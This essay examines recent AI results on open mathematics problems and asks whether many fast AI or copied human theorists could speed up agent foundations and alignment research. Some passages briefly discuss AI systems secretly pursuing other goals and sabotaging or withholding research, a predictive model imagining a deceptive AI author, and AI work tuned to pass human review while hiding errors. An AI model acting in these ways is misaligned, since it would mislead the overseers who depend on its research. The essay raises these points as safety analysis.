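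The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. The hypothesis was also on the list that OpenAI gave its agents in September. OpenAI announced no proof then, but Alpöge and Claude, another company's model, had one about ten weeks later. Failure after hundreds of researcher-years of machine effort was therefore poor evidence that the problem would stay open for long.

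### What people have checked

Most of these claims rest on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. The software confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the problem mathematicians care about.

The unit distance result is the most secure. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the original proof was 18 pages and that a later project translated it into 1.2 million lines of Lean. The translation was so long mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. Other mathematicians have published papers that build on the result. OpenAI released Lean proofs for all ten August results. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, warned that such proofs might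 not establish everything OpenAI claimed, but thought they looked good so far.

The Navier–Stokes proof is probably right, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that its Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid needs no outside force. By 25 November, nobody outside their team had reported checking that their formal statement matches the real problem, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

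Mathematicians have checked much less of the October release. OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Some of the manuscripts are unreadable even to specialists. One mathematician who tried to read a solution to a favourite problem said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

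Five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to examine the Yang–Mills proof said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the right problem. OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page written proof, and the physicists say they do not fully understand it.

Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the 17 million lines of code for the Riemann hypothesis proof and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98% or 99% certain of the proof. By 25 November, no outsider had reported confirming the formal statement of either this result or the newer Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand the argument.

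Once software has formally checked a proof, people only have to confirm that the statement it proves matches the original problem. Physicists could do this for Yang–Mills without following the proof, because a committee had written down the problem in advance. A machine-checked proof about logical counterfactuals would be much less useful, because researchers have not agreed on how to state the problem.

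### A controlled test on 68 open problems

Company announcements don't show how often AI fails. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that successes were announced but failures were not, and that outsiders often could not tell what the attempts had cost or how much people had helped. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to fix this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a list of problems chosen beforehand. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there. He chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

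Five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, without human guidance or internet access. Each attempt could use up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. These scores may understate mathematical ability, since a model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

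Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
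| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, posed in 1931 when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. In {1, 2, 4}, for example, the selections add up to each number from 0 to 7 exactly once. Doubling in this way gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest member is 2^(*n*−1), or half of 2^*n*. Erdős asked whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that it need not be, since for any positive fraction, however small, some such set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*.

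The table shows that repeated attempts achieved little. Problems 74 and 126 were solved every time, while all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run, so about eleven times the spending raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. In the economists' formula for research, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, since 11^0.4 is about 2.6. This estimate is very rough, because budgets varied and some of the money was spent on conjectures that Astra had already solved.

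Many of the successes also duplicated each other. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The twelve successful attempts would then contain seven distinct arguments. The test resembles the experiment Trammell proposed to find out when extra AI agents start to repeat each other's work, but these attempts ran separately, and agents that exchange messages might duplicate less.

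A better model seems to have helped more than extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI described the model that produced its September results as significantly more capable at mathematics than Astra. If the October results took only the modest average computing time that OpenAI reports, ability limited progress on these conjectures more than hours did. But OpenAI may have spent far more than the average on the hardest ones, so the comparison is not controlled.

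### Solving problems and building theory

Solving an open problem does not always require much new theory. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions often combine existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. They say that the work of understanding the ideas in their own five solutions has only begun. So far mathematicians have reused techniques from AI proofs, as they did after the unit distance result, but reusing techniques is far from creating a new area of mathematics with its own definitions and questions.

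Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in July, and several doubted that AI would be good at "theory-building", meaning inventing definitions and frameworks. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to keep supplying new theories while AI worked out technical details. Jacob Tsimerman, who also won a Fields Medal and then joined OpenAI's safety team, was sceptical of this division. He recalled that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it might win contests but would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence was consistent with either outcome.

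Those interviews took place before the autumn's results, and the Riemann hypothesis may be a better test. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it will take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the November proof contains one or the other. Nobody can tell yet which, because the proof is so long and poorly organised. If it contains a new theory, the claim that AI can only work within existing frameworks will be much harder to defend.

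Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, writes that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should say is often much more difficult than proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him to explain the limits of their test, which measures how well AI solves problems but not how well it finds them.

People had done some of this work before the test began. Several of Erdős's problems were not well-posed and could be read as more than one question, so Bloom chose the version that best captured the spirit of the original. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem that used the word "density" without saying which kind. The agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and a third is still open. To know whether Erdős was right, someone would still have to decide which reading he meant.

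Even among precise problems, the choice of which one to attempt can matter. One of the August results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answered a central question in group theory. Zvi passes on a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, two models already available, proved the same thing once people gave them the problem. He concludes that often the only barrier is asking the right question and letting the model work. Agent foundations has very few precise questions to give a model, compared with the long lists in mathematics.

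### Reports from agent foundations

The most direct report on using AI for agent foundations research is a forum reply, apparently by John Wentworth, that describes what "David" does when the two work together. This is probably David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author on natural latents, since another participant addressed a follow-up question to him. David tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average. The models worked best as an improved search engine, when they could find a known fact that was relevant. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding sentences that made no sense.

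This reply predates Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone asked whether the newer models were any different. One answer was that AI had already sped up the pair's programming dramatically but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. Another, apparently from Lorell, was that it was too early to tell. He was testing both models and found them clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well. The person who asked had noticed no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

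Faster programming could still help research on natural abstractions, where the theory is further along than the experiments. According to the same report, a coding model could quickly write simple tests, and these usually tested what the pair had asked for, though the model's research taste was mediocre. The theory still lacks a direct test, which would be to search for natural latents in trained networks. That is largely a programming job, but the researchers would still have to choose the latent and decide what counts as representing it.

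Other cases are more encouraging. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a forum post from October 2026, had substantial AI help with its mathematics. AI models also wrote the first draft of the mathematician Lionel Levine's public collection of AI safety problems. The collection is more interesting because it concerns posing problems as well as solving them. But a model can write a hundred pages of questions in an afternoon, and a long list is valuable only if it contains questions worth answering. We won't know how many of Levine's problems are worth answering until mathematicians try them.

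### Resolution's bet on automated theory

Resolution is a new non-profit that intends to test on a large scale whether AI can speed up alignment theory. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They aim to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has awarded Resolution a $160 million grant, of which $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

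In 2016 the same funder declined to give MIRI $3 million over two years, and the guaranteed part is 36 times that amount. Only some of it will go to agent foundations, one of many areas that interest Resolution. Its founders expect progress in one area to fill gaps in another, and think this happens faster when researchers talk every day than when separate groups exchange ideas every six months. They also want a single organisation because AI companies may share their strongest models only with partners that have good security.

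Resolution's main argument is that theory suits automation because it provides an extra way to discard bad ideas. An AI system can generate far more research than people can read, so the difficulty is telling real progress from apparent progress. Theoretical research can check ideas with proofs as well as experiments. If each method caught nine out of ten false ideas, and their failures were independent, only one false idea in a hundred would survive both. Resolution claims that a proof is worth a thousand experiments, and that even an incomplete one is worth hundreds.

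This argument works best for problems that are already stated precisely. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are certainly worse than the best human researchers at judging what is worth proving. It plans to collect data on how experts make these judgements so that models can learn from them, but says that nobody knows how to transfer this skill deliberately. It also says that some of the models' mistakes will be very hard to catch in work that depends on research taste. A proof about a simplified system would not remove the need to test a real one. Resolution therefore expects to begin with people and coding models working back and forth, rather than with agents running alone on a list of problems, as OpenAI's did.

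The agent foundations team that Gillen announced is now part of this organisation. Its current projects include game theory, a theory of concepts that builds on Eisenstat's condensation, and work on when one agent can legitimately trust another. Gillen says it isn't clear how much AI will speed up their research. His doubt deserves some weight because the team has an incentive to be optimistic about its new employer's central idea. He also expects the team's work to be of little use if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying it.

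Resolution's plans also suggest that people are scarcer than money. It says a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new teams is limiting how fast funders can spend, and worries that its own recruitment will make this worse. At first it does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentorship, although Gillen's team intends to take on interns and junior researchers later. If automation works, a few people with good research taste could direct a lot of automated work; otherwise, Resolution will compete with everyone else for the same few dozen theorists.

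### How much the contrast can show

The forum report provides the best evidence that stating problems is the bottleneck, because it compares different tasks done by the same people with the same models. The models helped when the question was already clear, by finding a known fact, completing a dense proof or writing a specified test. They failed when the pair needed a new idea about what to prove or define. This matches the results in mathematics, where models did well on lists of precise problems that people had spent decades compiling.

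Comparing the two fields is less informative because the most impressive mathematical results came from unreleased models, while the agent foundations reports concern publicly available ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures, although all were precisely stated. Researchers who found such models useless for novel theory may have been asking them for something too hard. A model as capable as the one behind the October release might do better, but no one has publicly reported trying one on agent foundations.

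The two kinds of report also count failures differently. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on only about one in eleven of the problems it received, and Astra failed on 66 of 68 in the controlled run, so a mathematician who tried either model on one hard problem a day would also find it useless on most days. The company publishes the successes, while a theorist describing ordinary work includes the failures too. A question typed during a working session also gets far less computing than a $300 attempt.

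Finally, two collaborators working on one topic are a very small sample, and their difficulties could have another cause. Companies can easily train models on precise mathematical questions because software can check the answers. Conceptual research has no comparable check, so models may be bad at it because they have had little useful feedback, not because stating problems is harder than solving them. The two explanations are difficult to separate, since automatic checking usually requires a precisely stated problem.

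A fairer comparison would use one model and one budget for both kinds of task. Researchers could give the model precise questions from agent foundations, such as improving the error bound in the theorem on natural latents or proving that no better bound exists. They could also ask it for definitions of optimization and have experts judge these alongside human-written ones, without knowing which were which. Success on the first task and failure on the second would be much stronger evidence that the bottleneck is stating problems. The first task would need little more than Epoch AI's existing setup, but the second would need judges who can recognise a good definition, and experts in agent foundations often disagree about which definitions are good.

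## What many fast humanlike theorists would and would not change

Today's AI models seem much better at answering precise questions than at posing new ones, so we can't tell from their record what a full substitute for a human theorist would achieve. Suppose we could run 1,000 copies of able theorists at 100 times human speed for one calendar year. They would put in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 thinker-years, about 380 times the high estimate for all work on agent foundations from 2013 to 2025. But each copy would have only 100 years for work in which each step depends on the last.

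We also have to assume that the copies want to do the work well. AI systems that secretly pursued other goals could sabotage their research or hold back their best ideas, and working faster would not make up for that.

### Speed shortens work that people cannot share

In Soares's toy model, aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years, including four pieces that each need 25 years of consecutive work. With *N* researchers working at *s* times human speed, the project takes at least

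*T* = max(1,000/(*N* × *s*), 25/*s*) years.

The number of researchers appears only in the first term, while their speed appears in both.

| Staff | Time to put in the hours | Time for the long pieces | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1 year | 25 years | 25 years |
| 100,000 people | 4 days | 25 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 4 days | 3 months | 3 months |
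| 40 copies at 100 times human speed | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

A hundred thousand ordinary people supply as many thinker-years per calendar year as the 1,000 fast copies, but they take 100 times as long to finish. In this model, 40 copies would do as well as 1,000. If the field had to replace its basic ideas three times in a row, and each replacement would take ordinary people 25 years, the copies would need nine months in total.

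Soares expects at most a few calendar years between the first rough artificial general intelligence and the point when alignment has to work. That is too short for even one of the long pieces at human speed, but it would allow several centuries of thought at 100 times human speed. However, AI developers could use the same kind of system to build more powerful AI sooner, which would shorten that period. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore thinks that holding back AI development would remain extremely important even if people succeeded in automating safety research (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025).

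### Work that keeps human pace

The three-month figure assumes that the work consists entirely of thinking. If some of it has to wait for the outside world, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. The law comes from a 1967 paper about parallel processors, according to *AI's most important number has never been measured*, and *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to scientific progress. If a share *h* of the work keeps human pace and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

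1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast.

| Share that keeps human pace | Overall gain when thinking is 100 times as fast | Time for a 25-year piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 times | 3 months |
| 1% | 50 times | 6 months |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 2 years 9 months |
| 25% | 3.9 times | 6 years 5 months |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 12 years 7 months |

If 10% of the work cannot be sped up, the copies could not finish even one of Soares's long pieces within the year. Making them think faster would hardly help, because the overall speedup can never exceed 1/0.1, or ten times.

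Much of the delay in ordinary science has nothing to do with thinking. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists slow hiring, visas, peer review and the years it takes to train a scientist. The copies would avoid most of these delays. New copies could start with everything earlier ones learned, and Trammell points out that AI researchers can share code and experimental records without years of education.

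Experiments are harder to speed up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a similar scenario, in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, take over every employee's job. The interviews pointed to computing power for experiments as a likely bottleneck. Those researchers were discussing how to make AI more capable, which often requires expensive training runs. Agent foundations researchers run few experiments, so the share of their work that can't be sped up should be smaller, but it would not be zero in work on natural abstractions. If a neural network takes a day to train, a copy would experience a wait of 100 days. Extra computers would let the copies train more networks at once, but would not make any one of them finish sooner.

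Human readers are slow too. If each copy wrote one paper for every year of thought, there would be 100,000 papers, and someone who read one a day would need 274 years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this kind of limit. In the model, an AI system handles familiar decisions and people must handle novel ones, so the share of novel decisions limits the overall speedup, like the slow share in Amdahl's law. New definitions of agency would presumably involve many novel decisions, so requiring human approval at each step could remove most of the copies' speed advantage.

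Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but theorists with time to spare could change that mix. They might spend a year of their own time designing one decisive experiment instead of running ten quick ones, or condense their papers into a few that people could read carefully. How much this helps depends on how well thinking can replace waiting. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats AI's effect on a field's speed as depending on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong such bottlenecks are. For pure theory, an estimate of a ninefold gain is probably too pessimistic unless people insist on following every step.

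### A thousand copies share the same blind spots

Copies of one person tend to overlook the same things. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Copying a dozen theorists instead of one would help, but the field would still have only a dozen starting points.

Researchers have measured this effect in AI models on a much simpler task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They split each error into a part that all of a model's answers to the same question had in common, and a part that varied from one answer to the next. The common part typically accounted for a share ρ of about 0.906 of the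 variation in errors. In that case, *N* answers from one model are worth only as much as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers are worth about 1.1. A thousand are also worth about 1.1, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Averaging the answers of 30 agents reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if the models had not leaned to one side or the other on each question.

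Humans also share some mistakes, but fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and says the correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, a thousand human forecasters would be equivalent to between three and ten independent ones, and a thousand AI forecasters with the models' correlation would be equivalent to 1.3. These figures are for estimates and forecasts, which depend heavily on remembered facts, and most of the models were small or old. Theorists can also find some of their own mistakes by thinking again, which rarely corrects a misremembered fact.

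How much harm it does for the copies to think alike depends on whether anyone can check their answers. If a computer can verify a proof, only one copy has to find it, and their similarity merely wastes effort, as it did in Astra's repeated attempts at Erdős problems. If the copies have to judge a definition by discussing it, the group ends up accepting the errors they share.

The copies' sameness also weakens the scenario's most attractive result, that a 25-year piece of work would take three months. In Soares's account, such work often has to wait for a new generation of researchers. A copy that had spent 80 years developing a theory might be as attached to it as a human researcher would be at the end of a career. The group could restart some copies from their original state and teach them the theory. They would come to it fresh, but with the same habits of thought as the copies who got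 stuck, whereas a new generation of humans would also include different people.

Optimists propose varying the theorists. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones, because people can alter artificial neural networks far more easily than brains. Different training, or different experiences after training, could produce researchers who start from different assumptions. Current models show that having several developers is not enough to make models differ in this way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's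 experiment, mixed teams of five similarly accurate models made errors 6.6% smaller than teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixed team did better than its most accurate member. None of those companies was trying to make its model disagree with the others, so deliberate variety might work better. But a theorist altered enough to see what the others miss may also be worse at everything else.

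### Problems beyond the copied thinkers

Copying researchers would end one kind of talent shortage. If a field has already found the one person in a thousand who can solve its problems, her rarity and single lifetime would no longer limit its progress. In the heavy-tailed model, where a few people achieve far more than everyone else, making 1,000 copies of the best researcher is much better than hiring 1,000 typical ones.

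If the field's problems require a theorist of exceptional ability, copying theorists would not help until the field has found one. Hiring raises the chance of finding one because each recruit is different, whereas a thousand copies of someone who falls short would all fall short. Running the copies faster might help if time can partly make up for ability, as when a slow student reaches the same proof as a quick one. But some ideas may be out of reach for a given mind however long it thinks, and nobody knows whether the missing definition of a logical counterfactual is one of them.

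Carlsmith lists this possibility among the ways that automated research could fail. In his worst case, no amount of work at the level of the best human experts would solve alignment, even if the experts used their results to build somewhat more capable researchers. He thinks people would then have to avoid building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human thinkers. Fast theorists could spend part of their century working out how to make themselves more capable, but each improved version would have to keep the original's aims, and agent foundations has not solved that problem either.

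### Telling good theory from bad

The right idea would help little if nobody recognised it among thousands of others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In some fields they check whether a number, such as a model's score, goes up. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they rely on experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think about it and argue. He considers humanity's record of judging conceptual research fairly weak, because disagreements there are widespread and long-lasting.

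Carlsmith classifies research by how it is checked, not by how deep its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. He does count logical induction and attempts to formalise agency. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved their theorems about logical induction, but a proof only establishes that a logical inductor has certain properties. People still have to decide whether those properties are what good reasoning about mathematics requires.

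Carlsmith argues that even if humans can solve alignment, and so can recognise a solution from other humans, they might find it harder to recognise one from AI systems. They usually have good reason to trust that other humans are trying their best. With AI systems, they might know less about how the work was produced and would have to rely more on the work itself. This would be less of a problem with copies of well-known theorists than with today's models, as long as a century of isolation did not change the copies too much.

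He mainly hopes that research that people can check will help them judge research they can't. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can arrive at them by working with that system. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Or they could train a system on moderately difficult problems, check its work on harder ones that experts can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can mark. Fast researchers could run many such studies.

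Agent foundations researchers could use the field's history to test how well people judge proposals. Someone who had never heard of logical induction could compare it with the earlier proposals that failed, and researchers could see which methods of discussion led to the right choice. But the field has few solved problems to use, and these may be the ones where a good answer was easiest to recognise.

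In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that philosophy may be harder to judge than other conceptual research. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, so they can practise on short-term questions, but philosophers never get that kind of answer. Some philosophical questions may also have no correct answer independent of how humans reason. An AI system might then predict exactly how people would extend a concept to a new case, yet extend it differently itself. Theorists copied from humans would probably avoid this problem, though they would also share the human tendency to disagree about philosophy for centuries.

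Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are more worried about mistakes that nobody notices. They argue that estimating whether the next AI system is safe depends on many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These include deciding what an experiment on a weak system reveals about a powerful one, and combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Even if every researcher is honest, the result could be a convincing but false assurance of safety.

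Their example has ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we initially think the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2^10 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance of danger. Now suppose that after reading them we still give the shared theory a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of danger is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is about fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

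Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why such errors would be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, produce more work than anyone can review, and share training data and methods. They may also rely on arguments that humans can't follow. Copies of human theorists would have human weaknesses, and nobody would need to train them to please reviewers. But they would be very similar to each other and produce enormous amounts of work, and by the end of their century they might use concepts that no outsider had time to learn. Reviewing would be easier if they chose their ten best papers, but people would then have to trust their choice.

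Physics shows how a false assumption can last. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory with forcing physicists to give it up. A thousand fast theorists starting in 1880 might have found relativity by thought alone, or they might have done a century's worth of work refining aether theory before anyone finished the experiment.

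### What criticism and proof could catch

The copies could look for each other's mistakes, and they would have far more time to do so than human reviewers do. If one reviewer misses one error in ten, three independent reviewers would all miss only one in a thousand. But if half of the errors that one copy misses are missed by every copy, one error in twenty would get past any number of copies.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate within teams of AI agents reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error essentially unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too, and underrates stronger ones. If the same is true of theorists, a group of copies would be poor at recognising an idea better than their own.

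Formal proof does not have this weakness, because a proof checker would reject an invalid step even if all 1,000 copies believed it. Proof can also indirectly support a definition, as when rival definitions of computability were proved equivalent. Similar agreement among the copies would be weaker evidence if they had all reached their definitions in the same way, but theorists with different training could provide some evidence of this kind.

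Another reply is that people don't need a complete theory. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, where Soares set out his model, suggests that imperfect methods might be good enough to align AI systems about as capable as humans. Those systems could then help to align slightly more capable ones, and so on, provided that nobody built AI faster than the methods improved. Similarly, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first automated researchers will not require major conceptual advances, although he assumes that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will. If they are right, agent foundations research could wait for the fast theorists, but the first steps would depend on the kind of safety estimate that Bowkis and colleagues think people may get wrong without noticing.

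### Earlier plans to use simulated deliberation

The idea of relying on centuries of artificial thought is older than today's AI models. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used it to define an AI system's goal precisely. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal, someone writes down a mathematical model of one human brain and of an environment where that brain can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI system's goal is whatever the brain would eventually decide on. The definition is precise even if nobody runs the simulation, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" is a definite number that nobody can compute. The AI system would estimate the answer as well as it could.

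Christiano thought this was the first precise specification of a goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. One objection is that an AI system might become powerful without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. It is also hard to say what would count as an acceptable approximation to centuries of thought. Another worry is that the system might influence the imagined thinker to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. One reply is that it could not do so if the thinker's deliberation took no account of the system.

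Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* argues that people can also leave it to the AI to understand decision theory. Human researchers would then not have to solve the problem of logical counterfactuals, but the AI would still need some way to make decisions before it had worked out the right one, and a bad initial method might prevent it from ever finding a better one.

Evan Hubinger and his colleagues considered a more practical version in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A model trained only to predict text could, for example, receive the opening of a paper from a future in which people had worked on alignment for many more years, and predict the rest. Their main concern was that the model might predict that a powerful AI system, possibly a deceptive one, wrote the paper. They suggested choosing a prompt that makes a human author the most likely explanation.

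Fast theorists would avoid some of these difficulties because their deliberation would happen. People could read the intermediate results, ask questions and stop the process, instead of acting on a guess about its conclusion. At 100 times human speed, a century of Christiano's imagined reflection would take one year. But nobody knows whether a human mind would still reason well after a hundred years of little but research, or whether its final opinions would be wiser than its early ones.

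### What the year would change for each kind of problem

Precisely stated questions would benefit most. The copies could work through neglected topics such as the embedded version of AIXI, look for a better error bound in the theorem on natural latents, and search published proofs for gaps like the one in the 2016 grain of truth paper. Software could check their proofs, so the only harm from their similarity would be some repeated work. Some hard questions might still go unanswered. If a century of their thought achieved as much as a century of ordinary attention to a famous conjecture, they would settle between 45% and 63% of such conjectures, based on the two rates estimated from Wikipedia's lists. Much of this gain might not require humanlike theorists, since present AI models already do well on precisely stated questions.

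For ill-posed problems, the result depends on whether the copies can both find and recognise the missing definition. Logicians took about five years after Gödel's theorem to define computability, which would be 18 days at 100 times human speed. Probability theory went 279 years without axioms, which would be nearly three calendar years for the copies if they took just as long. They might be quicker, because some of them could work on neighbouring subjects and develop the tools the definition needed, as the axioms of probability needed measure theory. If one of them produced a good definition of a logical counterfactual, the others could start proving theorems about it the same day. The group would do best to begin by agreeing on a list of properties that a right answer should have, as researchers did for logical uncertainty. Without such a list, the copies would probably end the year with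 many candidate definitions and no reliable way to choose among them.

In decision theory, a thousand copies of a philosopher who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would probably all take both boxes, and their agreement would be no evidence that they were right. Copying philosophers from both sides would at least preserve the disagreement. With a century to argue, they might find a formal theory that both sides could use, or identify the premise they disagree about.

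The copies could not achieve a goal that a theorem rules out, as Löb's theorem does for full self-trust. They could very quickly explore weaker kinds of trust and prove what each one allows. But more theorems would not settle which kind is enough for an AI system that rewrites itself, because that depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept.

Untested theories would improve as fast as they could be tested. The copies could write the software for a direct test of natural latents in minutes and design the next experiment while the first was running. The first results might come within days, because small networks take little compute to train. The copies would also give researchers like Altair a powerful artificial agent to study, which they have lacked. If a theory of concepts or agency failed to describe the copies, they would have a good reason to reject it.
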